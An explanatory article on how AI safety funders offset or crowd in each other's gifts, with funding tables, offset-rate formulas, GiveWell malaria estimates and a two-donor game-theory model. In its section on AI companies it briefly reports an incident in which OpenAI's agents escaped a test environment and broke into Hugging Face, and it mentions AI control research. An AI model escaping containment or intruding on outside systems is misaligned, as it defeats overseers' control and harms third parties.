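# Donor funging and strategic interaction among funders of AI safety work

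## Who funds AI safety work and why their choices depend on each other

AI safety work is research, policy work and training meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropy funds much of it. A few funders supply most of the money and often support the same organisations, so what one gives can change what the others have reason to give. In one form of this, which donors call *funging*, a funder gives a recipient less because somebody else has given it more. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can be used to analyse it.

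Suppose a research group needs $500,000 for a year's work on detecting deception in AI systems, and a large foundation is about to give it the whole sum. A week before it does, a private donor who doesn't know about the plan gives the group $100,000. The foundation might still give $500,000, in which case the group can hire one more researcher. Or it might give only $400,000, in which case the group does exactly what it would have done without the donor, and the foundation has $100,000 left for something else. The donor has then in effect paid for a grant of the foundation's choosing, possibly to a recipient the donor has never heard of.

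The *counterfactual effect* of a gift is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so the donor has to estimate the effect from what the foundation was planning and how it reacts to news of the gift. A gift that adds nothing to the group's budget can still do a lot of good if the foundation spends the money it saved on something worthwhile.

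How worthwhile that is depends on what the foundation's *marginal dollar* buys, meaning the next dollar it would spend or the last one it did spend. A funder with a limited budget tends to pay for the best proposals first and work down to its *funding bar*, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, has mostly operated this way. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that an extra dollar should do about as much good in any of the organisation's funds, and that money should otherwise move to the fund with the higher return. Berger adds that many of the best grants were far above the bar because staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less build the organisation before there was anything to pay for.

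A *funding gap*, also called room for more funding, is how much more money a recipient could use well. Gaps can stay open even when a rich funder thinks highly of the recipient. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) appealed for new staff at Coefficient Giving. A commenter who had evaluated grants for another fund responded by naming five groups that could absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from more than one source, some could do useful things with more money but nothing above Coefficient's bar, some had recently received a grant, and some were in a queue because no one had time to look at them. In the $100,000 example, if staff time limits the foundation, the money it saved may sit in an account for another year, and the donor's gift then achieves less, or achieves it later, than the foundation's bar would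 suggest.

Safety research is also often a *public good*, meaning that it benefits everyone who values it, whoever paid. If the group finds a reliable way to detect deception, the donor and the foundation both get what they wanted. Each funder therefore wants such work done but would prefer that someone else pay for it. Berger used the term "public good" when he told Ben Smith, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), that philanthropy has a lot of room to build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate.

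A party's *best response* is the choice that serves it best, given what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every party's choice is a best response to the others' choices. For example, two bakeries in a village, A and B, might each be deciding whether to open on Sundays. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B closes | B opens |
|---|---|---|
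| **A closes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B closes, A does better by opening (4 against 3), because it takes B's customers. If B opens, A still does better by opening (2 against 1). The same holds for B. So both bakeries open, which is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both owners would prefer that both close on Sundays. In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice, but the outcome need not be good for anyone.

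### The funders in late 2026

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly, keeps a running tally of who funds AI safety work. The figures here come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November.

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Its AI resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

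Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it moves comes from donors acting on its recommendations. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, works on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from well over a dozen donors for work in Asia and Europe, and takes none from the major AI companies or their employees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, runs similar rounds for a wider group of funders, including Tallinn and Moskovitz.

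The other funders are smaller. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is a multi-donor fund for urgent gaps, and Schmidt Sciences supports academic research. BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund (the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) give mostly to individuals and young projects.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Share of 2026 total |
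|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 5% |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2% |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funds | 7 | 33 | 2% |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

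These funders support some of the same organizations and projects. Muehlhauser wrote that many groups in a recent SFF round were earlier Coefficient grantees that Coefficient was happy to fund generously. AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI all back the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK's AI Security Institute. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and now makes its own grants. Some funders explicitly tie their contributions to what others give. In the launch plan for Lightcone Commons, Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on another $10 million from other people.

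Several numbers in the table are uncertain. Manifund describes Coefficient's $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general, which would overstate its spending on AI. But in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September, Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 is too high because it combines two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient puts its own 2025 total for the AI categories at $351 million.

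The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, and by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. According to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the foundation has approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million, but these newer figures cover every cause it supports, including disease research. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that no longer exists, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit on giving that also includes animal welfare. Manifund's figure for AISTOF is based on private communications, and its own grants database has a lower estimate of $25 million.

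### How concentrated the money is

On the table's figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. A single share leaves out how the remainder is divided, so it helps to calculate an *effective number of funders* as well. Write each funder's share of the total as s, square the shares, add them up and divide one by the result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four funders each have a share of 0.25, the squared shares add up to 0.25 and N is 4. If one funder supplies all the money, N is 1. Squaring gives large funders most of the weight, which is appropriate because a grant decision at Coefficient affects other funders' plans more than one at a fund a hundredth of its size.

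For 2026, the squared shares add up to about 0.33, of which Coefficient contributes 0.29, so N is 3.0. For 2025, N was 1.8, or 2.0 using Coefficient's lower count of its own AI grants. The thirteen listed funders are therefore about as concentrated as three equal funders would be, compared with roughly two a year earlier.

The true figure for 2026 is probably somewhat below three, because the table counts some donors under more than one name. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. His fortune also funds Coefficient, and moving that money to Coefficient's row lowers N to 2.9. If the OpenAI Foundation also spends only the $130 million it has mentioned, N falls to 2.6.

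AI safety funding is less concentrated among donors than it looks. Longview, Astralis and AISTOF all spend other people's money, and Coefficient directed over $200 million in 2025, across all causes, from donors other than Good Ventures. But the donors who take Coefficient's advice mostly see the same research and the same bar for funding, and who chooses the grants seems to matter more than who owns the money when predicting how a funder will react to a gift.

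### The money expected from Anthropic and OpenAI

These proportions may not last. In May, Nan Ransohoff (2026) argued in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would soon provide hundreds of billions of dollars in new charitable money. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, her estimate of about $370 billion combines the OpenAI Foundation's stake with the expected giving of Anthropic's founders and employees. If the owners spend 10% of that each year, charities of all kinds will receive about $37 billion annually. Ransohoff thought this could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster.

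One of the conditions was met in November, when Anthropic listed on the stock market at $83 a share. Nicole Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates the charitable money into parts that will be paid out at different speeds. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, with no payout timetable yet. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company matches at up to three to one, but many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. At $87.64 a share, the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth about $144 billion.

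Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled on recipients and may have to hold their shares for up to a year.

These sums depend on the share price. By early December, the shares stood 45% above the listing price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). At that level the $144 billion becomes roughly $198 billion, and the founders' pledge about $162 billion. A fall would shrink both just as quickly. TNW points out that a crash in AI shares would therefore also shrink the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies.

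OpenAI's part of the forecast looks slower. The company has postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Its foundation held interests worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The $1 billion the foundation has approved in the past eight months is about 0.6% of those assets, while Ransohoff's central figure is based on 10% a year.

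There is little evidence on how much of the money would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Pierre Chuzeville, July 2026) presents a scenario model, which he does not call a forecast. The model starts with the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and makes assumptions about when they can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. In the base case, the money available for AI safety in a strict sense rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, and its capacity does not catch up with the available money until 2033. That capacity figure looks low, given that Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, though on a wider definition of the field. The size of the 2028 increase depends heavily on both companies' shares becoming saleable at about the same time.

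New donors might not mean more independent decisions. Berger told Smith that he has "basically no idea" how large Coefficient will become, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Muehlhauser wrote in May that Coefficient was already advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If the new donors rely on the same few advisers, the effective number of funders could stay near three while the total grows several times over.

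In its September post, Coefficient says it has sped up its spending plans partly because a wave of new donors may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and expand, and Coefficient wants them to be ready when the money comes.

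## What funging is and how to calculate it

The *offset rate*, written φ (phi), is the share of a gift that other funders withdraw from the recipient in response. In the earlier example of a $100,000 gift to a research group, φ is 1 if the foundation cuts its $500,000 grant to $400,000, 0.7 if it cuts the grant to $430,000, and 0 if it leaves the grant alone.

Suppose a donor gives G dollars to a target project. Other funders withdraw φG, so the project ends up with (1 − φ)G more than it would have had without the donor. The other funders can now spend φG on their next use, meaning whatever they fund with money they did not expect to have. Let t be the good that a dollar does at the target and n the good that a dollar does in the next use, both as the donor judges it. The gift then does (1 − φ)G × t + φG × n of good. Dividing by G gives the value of each dollar:

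V = (1 − φ)t + φn

If φ = 0.7, t = 10 and n = 6, then 30 cents of each dollar stay with the target and do 3 units of good. The other 70 cents go to the next use and do 4.2 units, so V is 7.2. A project worth 8 units per dollar that no other funder would support is therefore the better gift, even though the target is worth 10 before accounting for funging.

A donor will rarely know φ to the nearest tenth, but can often decide by judging only whether it is above or below a threshold. The target beats an unfunged alternative worth a if φ is below (t − a) / (t − n), which here is (10 − 8) / (10 − 6), or 0.5. So the donor only has to judge whether other funders would withdraw an amount equal to more than half of the gift.

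The formula assumes that the gift is too small to change t and n, and that the other funder spends what it saves reasonably soon. It also covers only one round of giving, but a funder may respond a year later by renewing a grant for a smaller amount.

### When funging matters

Rearranging the formula gives V = t − φ(t − n), so funging lowers the value of each donated dollar by φ(t − n). The table shows V for a target worth 10.

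| Offset rate | Next use worth 10 | Next use worth 6 | Next use worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **φ = 1** | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **φ = 0.7** | 10 | 7.2 | 3 |
| **φ = 0** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **φ = −1** | 10 | 14 | 20 |

In the first column of values, the donor rates the other funder's next use of the money as highly as the target, so funging is harmless whatever the funging rate. In the last column, the donor thinks the next use is worthless, so all the offset money is lost. If the donor thinks the next use does harm, n is negative, and a heavily offset gift can do more harm than good.

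Because n depends on the donor's values, two donors can give to the same project, with the same φ, and lose very different amounts to funging. A donor who shares Coefficient Giving's priorities can use its funding bar as a rough value for n. A donor who thinks half of what it funds at the margin is useless should use a much lower n, and has more reason to look for projects that Coefficient Giving would never support.

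### Crowding in

*Crowding in*, also called leverage, occurs when a gift leads other funders to give more. The offset rate φ is then negative. With a one-for-one match, φ is −1, and in the running example V is 2 × 10 − 6 = 14. The two dollars that reach the target do 20 units of good, but the matching dollar would have done 6 units elsewhere.

GiveWell, which recommends the global health charities it finds most cost-effective, has changed its method for this calculation twice. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the methods with an invented charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, and the government would otherwise have saved 250 with its money.

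In 2011, GiveWell divided the full $10,000 by 1,000 lives, which gives $10 a life. From 2014 to 2016 it counted the government's money at half its face value, because the alternative was half as effective, and got $7.50. Now it counts only the charity's $5,000 and subtracts the 250 lives from the 1,000, which gives about $6.67. In the formula, the pill programme saves 0.1 lives per dollar and the government's alternative saves 0.05, so with φ = −1 each charity dollar saves 0.15 lives, which is also about $6.67 a life.

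The choice of method substantially affected GiveWell's recommendations. Compared with counting everyone's costs equally, GiveWell's current method doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity that relies on donated drugs. It lowered the estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation by a fifth, because other funders had funded some of the bednet distributions that the foundation turned down.

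### Restricted gifts and other backers

A recipient can undo a donor's choice even if no other funder changes its plans. Suppose a think tank has no restricted funds and spends 40% of its money on AI and 60% on biosecurity. A donor then gives $100,000 for AI work only. If the managers want to keep the same split, they move $60,000 of their unrestricted money from AI to biosecurity, and the AI programme grows by only $40,000.

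The arithmetic is the same as before, with 0.6 in place of φ and the value of the biosecurity work as n. But to predict how much money the think tank will move, the donor has to look at its budget rather than at other funders' plans. The think tank can move only the unrestricted money in its AI programme. If it had only $20,000 of that, at least $80,000 of the gift would stay where the donor wanted it.

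GiveWell makes a separate allowance for this when it assesses Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive drugs during the malaria season. *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) sets the allowance at only 5%, because the charity has little unrestricted money compared with the size of the programme. GiveWell knows of one occasion when Malaria Consortium could have applied for more money for these drugs but sought funding for a different programme, because the drugs were already well funded.

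Even if no funder has planned a grant that it could cut, the project might have found another backer without the gift. The donor can then replace φ with the probability that someone else would have funded the project. This is harder to estimate than a known foundation's reaction, because the donor has no specific backer to ask. The gift still lets the project start sooner, because it ends the search for money early.

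The other backer can also be an investor. Coefficient supported Theorem, which develops methods for proving that AI-written code is correct. Theorem began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. A donor to such a venture has to consider whether investors would have funded it at the start.

### GiveWell's malaria estimates

GiveWell's malaria work is the best documented attempt to quantify funging. GiveWell counts any case in which another funder would have paid as funging, so its offset rates are probabilities of replacement. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* compares two places where Malaria Consortium works, Togo and Nigeria's Sokoto State. The likely replacements are the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, the two largest malaria funders. GiveWell estimates a 20% chance that one of them would have paid in Sokoto and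 a 65% chance in Togo. It estimates that their money would otherwise do about 14% as much good as the malaria drugs.

A dollar therefore keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.828 of its value in Sokoto and 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14 = 0.441 in Togo. GiveWell states its final estimates as multiples of the good done by giving cash to poor households. Dividing those estimates by these discount factors gives roughly what they would be without funging.

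| | Sokoto | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another funder would have paid | 20% | 65% |
| Share of value left after funging | 0.828 | 0.441 |
| GiveWell's final estimate | 30x cash | 11x cash |
| Implied estimate without funging | 36x cash | 25x cash |

The discount factors differ by a factor of 1.9 and the final estimates by 2.7, so funging explains much of the gap. Sokoto would still rank higher without it, because costs and malaria deaths also vary by location.

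Using 14% in both places is a simplification. The figure comes from Burkina Faso, where GiveWell values the drugs at 0.105 units per dollar and the Global Fund's other spending at 0.015, or about 4.5 times cash. If the Global Fund's next use of money is worth 4.5 times cash everywhere, that is a larger share of a weaker programme's value. Togo's discount would then be about 52% instead of 56%, which is closer to 51%, GiveWell's largest reduction for any location.

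In the Burkina Faso estimate, a grant of $1 million produces about 105,000 units of value. If the Global Fund would have paid anyway, the grant in effect frees $1 million for the Global Fund's other activities, which are worth 15,000 units, so 90,000 are lost. GiveWell put the chance of this at 50%, so the expected loss is 45,000 units, or 43% of the grant's value.

GiveWell had reason to think replacement was likely, because the drug campaigns had covered the whole country since 2019 and the Global Fund had once before moved money to support them. But the Global Fund's malaria budget had levelled off while needs kept growing, which is partly why GiveWell lowered its guess of the chance of replacement from 60% to 50%. To estimate the value of the money's next use, GiveWell looked at how the Global Fund had reallocated money between 2017 and 2019. The possible uses ranged from about half as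 good as cash to almost 14 times as good.

These estimates remain guesses. GiveWell's range for the Burkina Faso reduction is 23% to 64%, which puts the programme's cost-effectiveness anywhere from 24 down to 11 times that of cash transfers. When a reader asked why the chance in Sokoto should be 20% and not 5% or 80%, a staff member replied that the estimates are "necessarily subjective". GiveWell has occasionally checked whether programmes it declined to fund found money elsewhere, and says it hopes to do this more. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* (2025) judged that other funders were unlikely to pay for the new districts.

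An AI safety funder could run the same check on the applicants it rejects. If most of them get the money elsewhere within a few months, φ is probably high for the applicants it accepts too, though other funders may also find the rejected projects less attractive. Economists have measured offset rates in other kinds of giving, but those rates may not apply to a field with so few funders.

### Who might withdraw money from AI safety work

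The most obvious alternative funder is another philanthropist. Coefficient supplies more than half of the money, so donors will usually want to know its plans first. Coefficient may be just as interested in their plans. If a donor and Coefficient would each fund the project alone if necessary, each gains by letting the other pay. This is called the giver's dilemma.

The grantee can also do the offsetting, by asking for less. GiveWell has seen national malaria programmes deduct the funding they expect from Malaria Consortium from their requests to the Global Fund. Similarly, an AI safety group with a planned budget of $1 million might receive $200,000 from a donor and then ask a foundation for $800,000. The foundation could grant the full request and believe that it never funges, even though φ was 1.

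A government could spend less on safety research or testing because philanthropists already pay for it. For malaria, GiveWell treats such a cut as close to a total loss, since it thinks the money the government saves does only about 5% as much good as the drugs. Nobody has published a similar figure for AI safety. According to TNW, Berger expects government to move more slowly than philanthropy on AI safety. A government that isn't yet ready to pay has no funding to withdraw. Berger also noted that the state AI safety institutes in the US and UK have struggled to keep staff.

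Philanthropic funding may sometimes lead governments to fund the same work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of AI control, safety measures that still work if an AI model tries to get around them. Coefficient funded early work on AI control at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and the UK AI Security Institute now works on it too. Coefficient also paid for Cybench, a test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which national institutes have adopted. That case is harder to classify. An institute that uses Cybench doesn't have to pay for its own test, which is an offset, but it may also do more testing because a good test exists.

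### AI companies that would have paid anyway

The last candidate is an AI company that would have paid for the same safety work itself. This possibility got more attention after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some people in the field argued that the incident gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety, so donors should expect more of their money to replace company money.

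The argument starts from what a company gains by making its models safer. It protects its brand, and it avoids lawsuits and new regulation. A company that cares only about profit will spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than a dollar spent elsewhere, for instance on making its models more capable. Call this level of safety work S. If donors spend d on safety work, and the company would otherwise have bought a share k of it, the company only needs to spend

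c = S − kd

Each donated dollar reduces the company's own spending by k dollars, so φ equals k. With k = 0.9 and a target worth 10, the gift is worth 1 if the donor thinks the company's next use of the money is worthless. If the donor thinks faster progress in AI capabilities is harmful and sets n at −2, the gift is worth −0.8.

A company cannot withdraw more than it was going to spend. If it had planned to put $2 million into a line of research and donors put in $10 million, it can withdraw at most $2 million, so φ averages no more than 0.2 over the whole gift. It therefore matters how much companies spend, but the evidence is poor. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson 2026) roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

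*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But this method counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams publish more. Neither source can show how a company responds to outside money, which would require comparing the company's spending on topics before and after donors began funding them.

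#### Which work companies have reason to buy

It's easier to say which kinds of work are likely to be substitutable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to other businesses. These businesses bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the company's safety investment. This supports the first half of the argument, at least for failures that cost customers money.

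A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found that 39% were about making better use of human feedback and another 24% were about understanding models' internal workings.

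They also assessed how much reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product gave companies a reason to do each kind of research. They found few or no papers, and did not expect the incentives to grow much, in three areas: building small models designed to misbehave so that researchers can study them, risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and designing systems that are safe from the start. Delaney and colleagues concluded that such work might progress slowly without money from governments or philanthropists. In the formula, k is low for these areas. Their count is more than two years old and leaves out unpublished research, so the list may be out of date, but it still makes sense to ask what each kind of work does for the company.

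Companies also have weak reasons to prevent harm that falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says private incentives are weakest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, for example, the victim suffers much of the harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies may avoid research whose results could hurt sales or bring in regulators. An outside grant for such research is unlikely to replace company money.

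*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory research, because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to competitors. The paper suggests public grants as a remedy, and possibly compulsory insurance, which could make insurers or AI companies pay for research jointly.

#### What the company does with the money it saves

The argument also assumes that a company moves the money it saves on safety into capabilities. Whether it does depends on why it was spending on safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes several possible reasons.

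In one, valuable employees push for safety, perhaps by threatening to leave, and the company agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost. The employees choose the measures that reduce risk most for that cost. If an outside group makes one of those measures cheaper, the employees can use the savings for the next measure on their list. The company puts less effort into the first measure, but n is the value of another safety measure, so the funging does little harm.

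In another case, the company wants to satisfy regulators, the public or staff who have not thought much about the risks. It does what these groups ask for, whether or not that reduces risk much, so it has no general safety budget that outside work could free up. A donor who funds a technique that nobody is demanding will displace little company money, but the company may never use the technique. A donor who funds something that a regulator already requires may save the company the whole cost.

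Some work loses much of its value if the company does it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, Redwood and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI. TNW reports that Redwood runs on philanthropic money, including a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient. OpenAI could have paid its own staff for a report, but readers would have had less reason to trust it. A donor who pays for independent scrutiny can therefore expect a low φ even if the company spends heavily on internal reviews.

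A gift might also reduce other safety spending by preventing small, visible accidents with AI systems. Accidents alarm companies and governments, which then spend more on safety. This effect is uncertain because it depends on several steps, and a government may react to an accident with rules that have little to do with its cause. The argument applies least to work that doesn't affect visible accidents, such as research on how to verify a treaty.

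The evidence suggests that company displacement is a serious concern for research that improves current products, and a minor one for independent investigations and for harms that customers do not pay for. Most technical research falls between these. For that research, donors can at least ask safety staff at the companies what they plan to do within the next year.

### Grantees that limit one funder's share

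Funders can also respond to other donors' gifts by giving more. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funder. Coefficient says this can create an implicit match, in which $1 from another funder unlocks about $1 from Good Ventures. It has also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors.

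Suppose a policy group will take no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures, which is willing to give it $3 million. Other donors have given $1 million, so Good Ventures can give only $1 million. If another donor adds $100,000, Good Ventures can give $100,000 more, so φ is −1. More generally, if the group accepts at most a share s of its budget from one funder, each dollar from other donors lets that funder give s / (1 − s) dollars more. That is 67 cents for a limit of 40% and 50 cents for a limit of one third.

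This works only when the limit is what keeps Good Ventures from giving more. If Good Ventures wanted to give the group just $800,000, the extra $100,000 would not increase its grant and might even reduce it. The result also depends on which money the group counts as coming from outside. Jaan Tallinn was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main funder for years, but Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, joined him in 2026. A group that worries about depending on Moskovitz should count his part of any grant from that fund towards the limit.

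Coefficient estimated in October 2025 that it could typically recommend gifts to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Matching can explain only part of this difference. If a gift brings in an equal amount that Good Ventures would otherwise have spent on a marginal grant, it is worth 2t − n. When the target is only as good as the marginal grant, this equals n, so the match adds nothing. For the gift to be worth 2n, the target has to be 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and for 5n, three times as good. Coefficient gives other reasons for its estimate, including excellent projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund at all. It was also trying to attract donors when it published the estimate, and its own spending has grown a great deal since then.

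For policy groups, the source of the money matters as well as the amount. Coefficient notes that a group working on European policy benefits from having identifiably European funders, and a right-of-centre group from right-of-centre ones. The offset formula leaves this out because it treats every dollar the same. If a European donor gives $100,000 to a group working on European policy and Good Ventures gives $100,000 less as a result, φ is 1 and the group's budget is unchanged, but the group can now tell officials in Brussels that more of its money comes from Europe.

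## Two donors who want the same project funded

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described the giver's dilemma in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). Alice and Bob both want to support a charity, and each is willing to fill its whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob is about to give, she does best to spend her money elsewhere, since Bob will fill the gap anyway. Bob has the same reason to hold back if he learns that Alice is about to give. Both therefore gain by hiding their plans and waiting for the other to decide first.

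Karnofsky's ideal is for Alice and Bob to be honest with each other and pay half each. Michelle Hutchinson suggested in a comment that they could go further by having one of them fill the gap and deciding together what to do with the rest of the money. This only works if they have similar values, in which case neither minds much who pays for what.

GiveWell had just faced a real case with the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. It thought the charity could use at most $6.3 million. A donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give the charity $1 million. This donor relied on GiveWell's analysis but was more enthusiastic about the charity, and would have put the maximum at $8.3 million.

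If GiveWell had counted the $1 million towards its target, it would have recommended $1 million less from everyone else, and the charity would have raised $6.3 million, the same as without the donor. If the donor had said nothing and given at the end of the season, the charity would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. The offset rate φ was therefore 0.5, on a scale from 0 for secrecy to 1 for full use of the information. Karnofsky thought that ignoring the information about the gift would be unfair to GiveWell's readers, and that using all of it would teach donors to keep quiet.

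David Barry, a reader, proposed other ways to set the target, including an average of the two maximums weighted by the money behind each. GiveWell expected to direct $3.3 million and the donor was giving $1 million, so the target would be (3.3 × 6.3 + 1 × 8.3) / 4.3, or about $6.77 million. But a donor could exploit this rule by exaggerating their maximum. If the donor's maximum had been $25 million, the same $1 million gift would have raised the target by $4.35 million.

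Barry preferred to replace the donor's maximum with $7.3 million, the most the donor could achieve by waiting, and to adjust the weights as GiveWell's contribution changed. These changes give a target of $6.52 million and an offset rate of 0.78.

### A model with two donors

Suppose donors A and B have $1 million each, and a project they both like best has a gap of $1 million. Each also has a second choice, which is worth 1 per dollar to that donor and 0 to the other. A dollar towards the gap is worth tA to A and tB to B, both above 1. Money beyond the gap is worth nothing. If A pays x and B pays y, in millions, the total value to A is

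tA × min(x + y, 1) + (1 − x)

where min(x + y, 1) is the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose B pays 0.3. Each dollar A adds is worth tA until A has paid 0.7, and nothing after that. A's second choice is worth 1 per dollar, so A pays exactly 0.7. In general, A's best response is 1 − y and B's is 1 − x. Any two payments that add up to 1 meet both conditions, so every division of the gap is a Nash equilibrium, including those where one donor pays all of it. There are no other equilibria, because either donor gains by paying more if the total is below 1, and a donor who is paying gains by cutting back if the total is above 1.

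With full information, the donors fill the gap and disagree only about who pays. Every dollar A gives to the project frees a dollar for B's second choice, which A thinks is worthless. This is the case with φ = 1 and n = 0 in the earlier formula for the value of a gift, where the gift is worth nothing to the donor.

This result depends on each donor being willing to fund the project alone. Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi (1998), in *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information*, give an example in which two people each value a project at 1. The project costs between 1 and 2 and is worth nothing unless it is fully funded. Many ways of splitting the cost are equilibria, but it is also an equilibrium for both to give nothing, because neither would pay the full cost alone.

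### How the project can go unfunded

#### Wrong guesses

Suppose tA = 2.5 and tB = 2, and each donor has to give its whole $1 million to one place without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the value to A first and to B second.

| | B funds the project | B funds its second choice |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds the project** | 2.5, 2 | 2.5, 3 |
| **A funds its second choice** | 3.5, 2 | 1, 1 |

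Unlike the two bakeries, these donors each want to do the opposite of what the other does. If each donor expects the other to fund the project, both give to their second choices and the project gets nothing. *Philanthropic coordination*, an effective altruism reference page, describes the same outcome.

There is also an equilibrium in which both donors choose at random. If A funds the project with probability p, B gets 2 by funding it and 1 + 2p by funding its second choice, so B is indifferent when p = 0.5. By the same reasoning, A is indifferent when B funds the project with probability 0.6. The project then gets nothing with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and both donors pay for it with probability 0.3. On average, A gets 2.5 and B gets 2, which is what each would get by paying the whole cost, so in this equilibrium neither gains from there being a second donor.

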